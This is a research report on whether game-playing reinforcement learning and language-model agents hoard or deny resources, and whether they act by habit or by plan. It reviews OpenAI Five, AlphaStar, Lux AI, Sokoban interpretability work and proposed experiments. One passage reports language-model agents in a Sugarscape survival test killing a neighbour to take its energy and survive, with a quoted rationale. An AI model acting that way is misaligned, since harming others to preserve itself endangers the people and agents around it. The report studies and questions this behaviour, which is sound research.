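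The direct bonus was strong at the start of a game. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second, so a win 20 minutes away was 9,000 steps in the future. With the discount factor of 0.9993 used for part of training, the reward of 5 for winning was worth only about 0.009 at that distance. A deny earned 0.15 immediately, about sixteen times as much. To stop the late game from dominating, the designers also reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% every ten minutes, so a deny earned only 0.054 after 20 minutes.

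It is unclear whether the agent would have learned to deny without the bonus. Berner and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the reward depended only on winning or losing, but they do not report how often that agent denied creeps. They raised the discount factor to 0.99996, at which a win 20 minutes away keeps about 70% of its value. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where a simple hand-written program scores about 100 and the version that beat the champions scores 254. It learned much more slowly and seemed to play less effectively in the opening, when denies matter most.

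That count would help settle the matter. If the agent trained only on wins regularly killed its own dying creeps when an enemy was about to take them, denying would be emergent for that agent, and OpenAI Five might also have learned it without the bonus. A cheaper experiment would be to remove only the 0.15 bonus and keep the subtraction. Any remaining denies would not depend on the bonus, but the agent would still earn an immediate reward for any gold the enemy missed.

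### Scripted purchases and stocks

OpenAI Five followed hand-written rules for which items heroes bought and in what order, the order in which they improved their abilities, which items they kept ready to use, and where the courier went. During training, the designers randomly varied the shopping lists by adding items that people often buy for each hero. This was the only use of human game data in the system.

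The script that bought items makes hoarding hard to judge. For the first part of the game, it kept each hero stocked with a fixed set of consumable items, such as healing supplies, and replaced each one the hero used. Unused healing supplies would therefore reflect the programmers' rule rather than a learned tendency to accumulate. Unspent gold would not be evidence of hoarding either, because the script made the purchases.

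The agent did control when to use what it had, and it hoarded less than human players. Berner and colleagues report that it more readily used resources and abilities with long recharge times, which humans tend to save for a better opportunity. The script replaced consumables automatically, so the agent had less reason to save them, but that doesn't explain its use of the slow-recharging abilities, which no script could replace.

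The agent also learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, although it had never seen a human game. Playing like humans therefore doesn't prove that an agent copied them. But people who knew Dota 2 well designed the agent's rewards, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards probably influenced its style of play.

### Human play in AlphaStar's training

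DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, received a game reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discounting. Any denial it learned from this reward alone would have been emergent. But *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2019), describes three ways in which training also used human play.

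The StarCraft II agent first learned by imitation, predicting players' actions from 971,000 recorded games by people in the top 22% of the rankings. It was already better than 84% of human players before it had learned anything from winning or losing.

Later, while the agent learned from its own games, the researchers penalised it when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. This penalty helped preserve habits copied from people, even if they did little to help the agent win.

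The researchers also rewarded agents for following human build orders, where a build order is the sequence of the first 20 units and buildings a player makes. They sampled a build order from the human games and gave the agent more reward the fewer changes it would take to turn its own sequence into the human one. If the human built a barracks, a refinery and a second base, and the agent left out only the refinery, the sequences would differ by one change. A second reward compared the full set of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. Each of these rewards was active a quarter of the time. During training, an agent might therefore have expanded early because the sampled human did. In the final tests against people, the agent chose its own openings.

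The rest of its training took place in what DeepMind called a league, where agents played against each other and against saved copies of earlier agents. The main agents were trained to beat all the players in the league. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which forced the main agents to fix them. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. But every agent started from the imitation policy, and the researchers periodically reset exploiters to it, so even new counter-strategies developed from human play.

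Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data contributed, in a simplified setup with one map and one match-up. An agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149. On the same scale, a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418. Starting from imitation raised the agent's rating to 1,020. Adding the penalty for drifting from the imitation policy raised it to 1,400, and adding the build-order rewards raised it to 1,540.

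In a post accompanying its *AlphaStar* paper (2019), DeepMind explains that an agent makes thousands of choices before it learns whether it has won, so without prior knowledge it would have almost no chance of finding a successful strategy. This makes emergent denial hard to study in StarCraft II. The agent trained without human data would be the cleanest one to study, but it was too weak for us to learn much from it.

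### Extra workers, lost Oracles and a plugged wall

The best-documented economic habit is building more workers than a player's bases can use efficiently, which an earlier version of AlphaStar did when it beat two professionals in matches in December 2018. The January 2019 announcement of those matches, also titled *AlphaStar*, lists this among the strategies that replaced risky early attacks as league training went on. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a match report on the esports site TL.net, includes the surplus workers among choices that professionals would question. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher who also followed professional StarCraft, observed that the agent never stopped building workers, even when this delayed its first new base.

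This looks like hoarding because human players usually stop building workers once an extra one adds little. Irpan suggests that the spare workers were insurance against raids. For example, if the first 16 workers at a base each bring in 60 minerals a minute and any beyond that bring in 20, six extra workers add 120 minerals a minute in peacetime. If a raid kills six workers, a base that had 22 still has 16 and earns 960 a minute, while a base that had 16 is down to ten and earns 600, so the spares now add 360 a minute. By the definitions used here, workers kept to cover such losses are a reserve, not a hoard. Workers beyond the largest number the agent ever lost could still count as hoarded if they added nothing to its income.

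DeepMind's account suggests that the agents' habit of massing workers came from the league, but Irpan notes that human players had done it before, so it may have started as imitation. DeepMind also gave some agents in this early league extra objectives, such as winning while building more of a particular unit. It did not name the units in its announcement, but if workers were among them, the designers would have rewarded the surplus directly. Most likely, the agents picked up the basic habit from human play, and the reward for winning strengthened it.

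The January announcement also describes agents that sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt an opponent's workers and economy. This is clearer denial because the agent gives up two expensive units and gains only if the opponent loses more. However, raiding workers is a common human tactic that the agents could have copied, and the announcement does not separate the raid from the decision to give up both units for it.

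Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* reports an example of exclusion by a later version of AlphaStar. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked with the team, showed a game in which the agent used a single unit to plug a gap in a wall of buildings. Oriol Vinyals, one of the researchers, credited reinforcement learning and especially the exploiters, which would probably have sneaked through any hole. Human players build such walls too, so the habit probably came from a mix of copying and reward, as with the invented agent that walled off a quarry.

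The most direct test of denial in StarCraft II would be how often AlphaStar's attacks on new bases stopped an opponent from expanding, but Vinyals and colleagues do not report this. Their chart of the units that agents built during the league also can't show whether the agents built extra workers, because it leaves workers out for clarity.

DeepMind tested the later AlphaStar online at three stages (after imitation alone, partway through the league and at the end) and released the recordings. Researchers could use these to count the workers it built, the enemy workers it killed and the new enemy bases it destroyed at each stage. If the imitation agent did these things as often as the final one, the league added little. If they became much more common, the reward for winning probably shaped them. Opponents also got stronger from one stage to the next, so a fair comparison would have all three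 versions play the same opponents from the same saved positions.

### Guarding wood without human games

The Lux AI competitions offer smaller strategy games that agents can learn from scratch. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition*, trained an agent for the first season's game without human games to imitate. Two teams of workers gather wood, coal and uranium and build cities out of square tiles. The tiles burn fuel every night, and a city that runs out disappears. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins.

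A worker can't enter a square occupied by an enemy worker or city tile, so teams can use both to block each other. The agent's workers learned to stand in a diagonal row and advance or retreat together. If one died, another took its place. Since workers can't move diagonally, enemy workers can't pass through an unbroken diagonal row. The row also spans about 1.4 times the distance of a horizontal or vertical row with the same number of workers. Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to expand territory and limit the enemy's movement.

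The agent also built cities in long rows, like walls, and put them beside woods to keep the enemy away. In one game against a weaker agent, it gradually surrounded its opponent with cities and controlled every resource on the map by turn 120, which counts as exclusion if the opponent could not get back to those resources.

Wood in this game works like the apples in the commons game. A square of trees grows by 2.5% a turn, so one with 400 units of wood gains 10 and one with 40 gains 1. A square that workers strip bare never recovers. The agent learned to leave trees standing, and in some games it collected more than five times the wood that was on the map at the start. As with the lone tagger's apples, this restraint helps most when rivals can't reach the trees.

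In a game that Chen and colleagues tracked, the Lux agent saved fuel rather than hoarding it. Its store grew until turn 240, and then the agent drew on it to build more city tiles. As the end approached, it also cut down the trees it had protected, and some of its cities finished with very little fuel. Unlike the fruit traders in the simulated economies, the agent could see what turn it was, and it used up its stock while that could still help it win.

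Its rewards came in three phases. In the first, it earned small rewards for gathering fuel, doing research and building workers and city tiles. In the second, it earned a reward only at the end of the game, equal to

$$\pm\sqrt{|N_{\text{self}} - N_{\text{op}}|}$$

where the two numbers are its own and its opponent's city tiles, and the sign is positive for a win. In the third, it earned 1 for winning and −1 for losing. An agent that finished the second phase's game with 30 tiles to its opponent's 20 would earn 3.16. If it had held the opponent to 14, it would have earned 4, exactly as much as if it had built six more tiles of its own.

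The second phase therefore rewarded the agent for keeping its opponent small, but no phase rewarded it for forming diagonal rows or guarding woods. The agent discovered those methods itself, so they are emergent. The same reservation applies as for hide-and-seek, because the contest made it worthwhile for the agent to hold its opponent back.

Two measurements would strengthen or weaken the case. Chen and colleagues found that five or more workers generally stood in a diagonal row more often as training went on, but they did not measure how much wood the row kept from the enemy. One could measure this by replaying the same moments with a worker missing from the row and comparing how much wood the enemy reaches. One could also check for diagonal rows in a version they trained without the second phase, which won about 70% of its games against the program that had won the competition, compared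 with more than 90% for the full training. If that version formed the rows too, they did not depend on a reward for the size of the gap. With only the final phase's reward, the agent hardly learned anything and won almost no games, so it needed some shaping to learn any strategy.

*Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023) describes an agent for the second season of Lux, in which players begin by choosing where to put their factories. A hand-written rule made that choice based on the positions of ice, ore and enemy factories, so if a factory kept an opponent from the ice, the agent had not learned to put it there.

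### Strategy agents in 2025

*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online game in which players spread armies across a grid and try to capture the enemy's general. Land produces new soldiers at regular intervals, and the agent learned to capture enemy land just before those soldiers appeared. It also often held isolated groups of cells inside enemy territory and launched surprise attacks from them.

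Well-timed captures are partly denial when they take enemy cells. If every cell produces one soldier, an agent that takes an empty cell just in time gains one soldier. If it takes an enemy cell instead, it gains one and the enemy loses one, so half of the two-soldier swing comes from the enemy's loss. The islands are harder to classify because the agent took land from the enemy but used it as bases for attack, and holding a few cells does not by itself keep the enemy out of the area.

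The paper lists both habits as emergent because the agent acquired them during self-play. This does not meet the narrower definition used in this report, because self-play can strengthen a copied habit as easily as it can produce a new one, as AlphaStar's walls suggest. The agent also sometimes got stuck in a single mode, which matters for judging its motives. In one game it kept capturing castles without responding to an attack on its own position, and an observer who saw only the captures might have described them as a determined effort to control the map.

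Some newer designs split decisions between two levels. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes a system for real-time strategy games in which the upper level chooses a broad strategy and the lower level moves the units. If designers wrote the list of strategies by hand and included "attack the enemy's new base", an agent could learn when to deny its opponent a base without having discovered the tactic itself. Calling the denial emergent would require showing that the agent found the attack using only general orders to move and fight.

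## Habit or plan: whether these agents look ahead

The agents that locked ramps in hide-and-seek and tagged rivals in Gathering learned by trial and error. Nothing in their training searched through possible futures, so it is tempting to conclude that they acted out of habit. The inference runs as follows:

1. The training method contained no search.
2. So the trained network does no search.
3. So its behaviour is habit.

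A training method determines how a network's weights change after each batch of experience, but it doesn't settle what the trained network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. Training can produce a network that compares several routes before the agent moves, even though no programmer wrote a search procedure, if comparing them earns the agent more reward and the network has enough layers or memory to do it.

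An agent that does not search may still be following a plan rather than a habit. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, the process of generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. An agent could settle on ten moves and follow them without considering an alternative. That is more than responding to each cue as it comes, but less than explicit planning, which requires a comparison.

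### What Leibo and colleagues meant by habit

Leibo and colleagues assumed that each agent in Gathering learns as if the other were part of the environment. They call this a kind of "bounded rationality" because the agents do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning. An agent never works out, for example, that tagging more often might teach its rival to tag back. This limit applies to learning over many episodes and leaves open whether an agent looks several steps ahead within one. A chess player, similarly, can calculate moves without ever wondering how an opponent trains.

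Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation. They say this because the agents learned by deep Q-learning, and algorithms of that class are a leading theory of how animals form habits. But the training method alone does not show that the agents' behaviour is habitual.

The network's design is a better reason to call the tagging a habit. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units each and no memory. It took in one image and put out eight numbers, one for each action. The same image always produced the same numbers, so an agent could not improve its move by taking longer to choose. Any look-ahead would have had to happen in a single pass through the two small layers. To compare chasing a rival with picking apples, those layers would have had to represent where both agents would be several steps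 after each choice.

A simpler account is that the network assigned a high value to firing when a rival stood in certain positions. That value was an estimate of future reward, which Q-learning had trained the network to make. But the network learned the estimate over millions of training steps, and the agent only had to look it up during play.

This argument depends on the network's size and lack of memory, so it doesn't apply to every agent in these games. OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters and a memory of 4,096 units, and the hide-and-seek agents also had memory.

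### A network that learned to plan

The best evidence that model-free training can produce look-ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built a network for this game whose memory is laid out like the grid, with a set of numbers for each square. Its three layers each run three times before every move. They gave it no model of the rules and trained it by ordinary trial and error. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of the test levels. A version with a standard memory, not laid out like the grid, solved 74%, and an agent designed to simulate the future with an explicit model solved 84%.

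Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. Their network met all three tests. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy and let it process the opening position for six extra steps before moving, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. A fixed link between cue and action would not benefit from extra processing of an unchanged board. But a large collection of heuristics might, if it needed several rounds of computation to settle on a move, so the improvement does not prove planning.

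Bush and colleagues therefore looked inside such a network to see whether it forms, evaluates and acts on plans, their three conditions for planning. They first labelled every square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. They labelled the agent's own movements in a similar way. These labels can't be known until the episode is over, so a network that represents them at the start is representing its own future actions.

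To find out whether it did, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that try to read a label from a network's internal numbers. For a square whose memory holds the 32 numbers $g$, the score of label *k* is

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights. The probe picks the label with the highest score. With five labels it has only 160 weights, too few to solve a puzzle by itself. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. So the network must have worked out much of its future route before the probe read it.

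Across the whole board, the predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the network first laid out an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes matched its later moves more closely with each round of computation. The evidence that the network evaluated its plans is weaker than the rest, because it relies mostly on examples like the blocked route.

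The last test was to change the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changed with it. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the memory at selected squares:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers added the weights for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that leads along it. With these edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of tests and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of tests respectively.

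Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds these routes. It stores them in "path channels", each of which represents one direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, so they encode where a push takes a box. The network therefore learned part of a model of the game without being given one. Obstacles contribute negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it so that another can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only one is left.

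To test how much the agent depended on these channels, the researchers repeatedly wiped the values stored in all 59, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

Whether this amounts to search is less certain. The 2024 study found no sign that the network held several plans at once or scored them, and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. The 2025 study did find rival routes active together and a mechanism for choosing between them. The network usually chooses the route that connects box and target first, which tends to be the shorter one. It therefore compares sequences of actions before choosing, as explicit planning requires, but it does so with a rule of thumb rather than by adding up rewards.

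The Sokoban results refute the claim that model-free training can only produce habits, but they don't show that the hiders planned to lock the ramps. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and there is no opponent to predict. The network's grid-shaped memory also suits the puzzle unusually well. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network and in an agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

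### Predicting which towers OpenAI Five would attack

A Dota 2 hero that attacks a tower might be following a plan to destroy it and take territory from the enemy, or it might be hitting whatever gives the most reward in the next few seconds. Berner and colleagues raised this question about OpenAI Five and tried to answer it using the agent's memory.

The researchers attached small networks to the memory and trained them to predict whether the team would win, where the hero would rank among its teammates in total resources, and whether the hero would soon help to destroy each enemy building. Training normally adjusts all the layers that contributed to an error. For the building predictor, the researchers blocked this adjustment at the point where the predictor joined the memory, so it could not alter the agent and had to work with whatever the agent already stored.

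Training data came in 30-second pieces of play, most of which ended before the outcome was known. For those pieces, the researchers used the predictor's own estimate at the end as the target for its earlier predictions, much as Q-learning updates one estimate from the next. They also discounted the building predictions over a two-minute horizon, so these scores are not plain probabilities. For example, a tower that was certain to fall in two minutes would score roughly 0.37.

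Berner and colleagues then followed the scores through the first game against the world champions. In several cases all five heroes' scores for a building rose, and all five then attacked it. In a few cases one or two heroes had low scores, and the replay showed them busy elsewhere on the map. Once, two heroes attacked a tower and their scores went up, but enemy heroes chased them away and the scores fell to zero. The team's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later without them.

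These results show that the memory held information about what the hero would do next, but they don't show that the hero acted on a prediction. The memory also reflected where the hero stood, how damaged the tower was and which enemies were near. From those facts, a spectator or a small trained network could often guess that the tower was about to be attacked. The drop to zero is consistent with the hero abandoning a plan, but equally consistent with it reacting to enemies from moment to moment.

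Two of the checks from the Sokoban work would help. One is to train the same predictor on the agent's raw observations. If it did equally well, the original predictor's success would be little evidence of what the agent had worked out. The other is to edit the agent's memory until the score for one tower falls and the score for another rises. If the hero then walked to the other tower, that would be good evidence of a plan. Berner and colleagues do not report either check for the building predictions.

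They did use some of the other predictions outside the agent. The hand-written shopping script used the predicted ranking to decide which heroes should buy items for the team, and a separate program used the predicted chance of winning to choose heroes before a game. These predictions affected play because programmers connected them to those programs, which doesn't show that the agent's own policy relied on them.

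### Information that a network holds but does not act on

The 2024 Sokoban study shows how much a probe's predictive accuracy can differ from its influence on the network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four probes on the same network, then edited the network through each one and counted how often the network's action changed to match the edit. The prediction score below combines two kinds of error and has a maximum of 100.

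| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing through it rarely changed what the agent did. The prediction score alone therefore does not show that the agent first picks a box and then acts on that choice. The failed edits do not prove that the agent makes no use of the information, either. According to the 2025 study, these probes also give weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan, which makes them poor tools for changing it.

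Language models can show the same gap in their choice of actions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate small grids with hidden obstacles. They used a probe to predict, from each model's internal numbers, which move would bring it closest to the goal. In 34% to 58% of the positions tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. Editing those numbers along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. An edit based on how the numbers change with the values of the moves worked better.

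A chess network can look ahead successfully and still choose a different move out of habit. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without the search program that normally accompanies it. Earlier work had found that this network represents future moves and uses them. Sandmann and colleagues converted the network's state after each layer into a ranking of moves. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate.

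The look-ahead was still working in those positions. The researchers could read the later moves of the winning line inside the network, and disturbing them made it less likely to play the correct move. But most of the solutions required a sacrifice, and the last layers generally favoured safer play, which overrode the correct calculation. When the researchers pushed the network away from safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

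Leela's network learned to match the moves that a search program examined most, so it can't show whether training without search can produce look-ahead. It does show that a single network can contain both a plan and a habit, so it may be more useful to ask which one determines a given action than which one the agent has. A hider might represent the whole route a seeker could take to its shelter and still lock the ramp only because the ramp is in front of it.

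### No such test on an agent that denies

No published study appears to have read a plan from inside a hoarding or denying agent and then changed the plan to see whether the behaviour changes. The work on OpenAI Five comes closest. The agent did deny territory, and predictions about buildings were read from inside it, but the work did not include changing the plan to test the effect on behaviour.

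The closest work on how one agent represents another studied cooperating agents. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained agents to spread out over a set of landmarks. A linear probe could predict from one agent's internal activations which landmark each of the others would end up covering. The agents had also developed preferences for particular landmarks, so the probe might have succeeded partly by learning where each agent usually goes. Still, an agent that denies resources would need this kind of information, because it has to track what its rival is about to reach.

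Hide-and-seek would be a good place for a full test. Researchers could train one probe to predict from a hider's memory where each ramp will be when preparation ends, and another to predict where the seekers will climb. They would also train the same probes on the hider's observations for comparison. Then they could edit the hider's memory so that it no longer represents the seekers as heading for a ramp, without changing the hider's view of that ramp. If the hider stopped locking the ramp, the lock would depend on a prediction about the seekers. If it still locked the ramp, a rule triggered by seeing the ramp would be the better explanation. Random edits of the same size would show whether the hider stopped only because the edit disrupted its memory.

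An easier test, which needs no probes, would be to freeze the game for a few steps at the start while the hiders' networks keep running on the same observations. If the hiders then locked ramps in a better order, or left alone ramps that seekers could not reach, they would be using the extra computation. If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because some agents that plan may already have enough time.

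### Programs written by language models

Agents built on language models can write out their reasoning before they act, but they can also look ahead without writing anything down. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku selected a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it. When researchers suppressed that word or inserted another, the model wrote a different line.

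In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) used language models to write whole policies for Gathering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received a description of the game and wrote a program that chooses an action at every step. Ten agents all ran that program on a map with about 120 places where apples grow. Each model revised its program three times, each time after receiving feedback on the result. In one condition, the feedback was only the average reward per agent. In the other, it also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, but the model's instructions were still to maximise reward.

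A program written with the reward alone divided the map into vertical strips, one for each agent, and included detailed rules for combat. Under these rules, an agent fired whenever one more hit would remove a rival straight ahead, turned to line up such a shot, and chased wounded rivals within eight squares. In a program written with the additional measures, agents never fired. At each step, the program worked out which agent could reach each square soonest and sent each agent to the apples in the area it could reach first. An agent whose area had no apples waited there for one to grow back, and went elsewhere only as a last resort. These agents still held territories, but they didn't keep others out, because none would fire at an agent that strayed.

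These examples come from representative runs and don't show how often the models wrote combat rules. The difference in reward was also small. The ten agents collected 4.58 apples per step in the first condition and 4.59 in the second with Gemini, and 3.47 and 3.53 with Claude. Each apple takes 25 steps to grow back, so the 120 places where apples grow can yield at most 4.8 per step, and both sets of Gemini programs came close to that limit.

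Gallego also tried Cleanup, where apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. An agent loses a point when it cleans, but everyone benefits. One program, written by a model given only the reward, let only four of the ten agents ever clean. A model given the additional measures as well wrote a program that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. Gemini's agents earned 54% more with the additional measures. From the reward alone, the model could not tell whether too few or too many agents were cleaning. Low sustainability indicated too few, and low equality indicated too many.

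Neither game tests whether deliberation leads rivals to deny each other resources, because all ten agents run the same program and the model is judged by their average reward. An agent that tags another is tagging a copy of itself. In Cleanup, a penalty shot takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, so each hit lowers the group's total by 51. The combat rules in Gathering were a mistake. The instructions may have encouraged this mistake by describing the beam as a way to remove rivals and providing functions for finding "opponents" and for an "exploitative" action.

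The finished programs also make it harder to separate habit from plan. The language model reasoned at length, but only while writing them. During play, a rule such as "chase a wounded rival within eight squares" works like a learned heuristic. Someone who watched only the game could not tell whether the rule came from long deliberation or from millions of steps of trial and error.

### Language models with nothing to eat

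In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) have language models choose agents' actions during play. The world is based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that forage on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and a food source gives 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can share energy, and they can kill a neighbour to take its energy. The instructions include these rules but no goal. At every step, the model writes a summary of its situation and its "thoughts and feelings", then chooses an action.

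In the test of extreme scarcity, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with eight models, then ran it again after telling the agents, in one added sentence, that they were players in a simulation game. The table shows the proportion of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" version | Shared | Shared, "game" version |
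|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the additional sentence and in one of six with it. A gap that wide, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The differences between models are large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are not very reliable.

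The attacks were also closer to robbery than to denial, because the attacker gained the victim's energy and the map had no food left to keep from the victim. At one unit per step, the stolen energy could keep the attacker alive for at most another 20 steps. The behaviour was also probably not emergent in the sense used here. No reward shaped it during the experiment, and Masumori and Ikegami trace it to the human writing on which the models trained, which is full of reasoning about survival.

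Before attacking, one agent wrote that taking the other's energy "may be the only way to survive", which reads like a plan and does consider a consequence. But GPT-4o attacked less often when given the sentence about a game, which changed neither the rules nor the energy at stake. An agent that decided purely by comparing consequences for its survival should have attacked about as often with that sentence as without it. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It is at least as likely that the wording led the model to continue a different kind of story. One could test whether the written reasoning matters by replacing it with reasoning that leads to sharing and seeing whether the model still attacks.

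### Does deliberation raise or lower denial?

None of these experiments compares the same model with and without deliberation. All the agents in the survival test reasoned in words, including those that never attacked. The agents trained by trial and error differ from language models in many other ways, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of deliberation.

Better reasoning could make an agent more or less likely to tag its rival, depending on whose reward the agent is trying to increase. In the earlier worked example from Gathering, tagging left a patient agent 8.11 ahead in discounted reward, so better reasoning should make an agent that considers only itself more likely to tag. It should make an agent that counts the rival's reward equally less likely to tag, because the apples the agent gains are ones the rival would have eaten. The pair gains nothing overall and may lose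 some apples while one of them is aiming.

The evidence from language models roughly fits this. In Guo and colleagues' shared orchard, the Claude agents began by letting apples grow back, but they concluded in their notes that restraint was not worth it while others stripped the trees, and this reasoning moved them towards taking more. In Gallego's experiment, the model was responsible for all ten agents, and when given fuller information, it wrote a program without combat.

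Deliberation may also help agents more in discovering how to deny resources than in deciding whether to do it. The hiders played 100 million episodes before they began to take the ramps away, and small networks in Gathering may never have learned to aim well. A language model can read that a beam removes rivals and try it on the first step, so it may deny resources in situations where an agent trained by trial and error would never have discovered how.

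A direct test would run one language model in the same orchard with and without written reasoning. Half the agents would aim to maximise their own harvest and half the group's. Researchers would restart saved moments with and without each shot to measure how many apples the rival lost because of it. If reasoning increased denial among the selfish agents and reduced it among the others, the result would support the view that deliberation mainly makes agents better at pursuing whatever goal they have. If it increased denial in both groups, researchers would need to explain what in the reasoning itself caused the increase, perhaps something picked up from human stories about scarcity.

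## What a cheap learned rule is, and whether it persists when it stops paying

A hider that locks every ramp it sees follows a simpler rule than one that works out which ramps the seekers could use. In training, the two rules lead to about the same reward because nearly every loose ramp is a threat. But the simpler rule doesn't check whether locking is still useful, so an agent that relies on such a rule might go on hoarding or denying resources after it has stopped gaining anything from doing so.

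### Three meanings of "cheap"

A learned rule can be called "cheap" if it takes little computation to apply, fits in a small network, or takes little training to learn. A rule can meet one of these criteria and fall far short of another.

Ramp defence takes little computation to apply. The standard hide-and-seek network has 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five, and a hider runs it once per step. Yet Baker and colleagues needed 31.7 billion steps of play to produce ramp defence, most of them in the earlier stages.

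Baker and colleagues also compared two networks of similar size. One used self-attention, which relates each object in the arena to the others, and the other only pooled information about all the objects. The self-attention network reached ramp defence in fewer episodes but took slightly more wall-clock time, because it did more computation per decision.

A rule that is quick to apply may still need a fairly large network, as tagging in Gathering seems to have. But the size of the whole network only sets an upper limit on the size of any one rule, since the same network also controls movement, building and memory. To measure the rule's size, one could train smaller and smaller networks to copy only the hider's decision to lock, and find the smallest that still matches it 95% of the time.

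Long training does not make a rule more selective. If every loose ramp is dangerous for billions of training steps, nothing rewards a hider for recognizing a harmless one.

### Does the behaviour follow the cue or the payoff?

To find what triggers a behaviour, researchers can stop training, change one feature of the game and see what the agent does. The agent must be able to observe the change. If it can't tell that the behaviour no longer earns a reward, it will continue whether or not its choices depend on expected reward.

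Take an agent that learned to tag its rival when apples were scarce. It might fire whenever a rival is in range, or only when it also sees few apples. Or it might work out whether removing the rival would bring it more apples. These hypotheses predict different results:

| Test | Cue is a rival in range | Cue is a rival in range and few apples in view | Agent weighs the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
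| Scarce apples, as in training | fires | fires | fires |
| Plentiful apples within reach | fires | doesn't fire | doesn't fire |
| Scarce apples within reach, many more visible behind a wall | fires | doesn't fire | fires |

Suppose the agent fires 20 times per 1,000 steps in the ordinary game. If it also fires about 20 times in each of the other two tests, the rival alone is the cue. If it fires 20, 0 and 0 times across the three tests, it is responding to the number of apples in view. A result of 20, 0 and 20 would suggest that it weighs the payoff but wouldn't prove it, because the agent might be using another cue that matches the payoff in all three tests, such as the distance to the nearest apple it can reach. Researchers should also check that the agent still picks apples competently, because an agent that starts walking into walls has merely been confused by the change.

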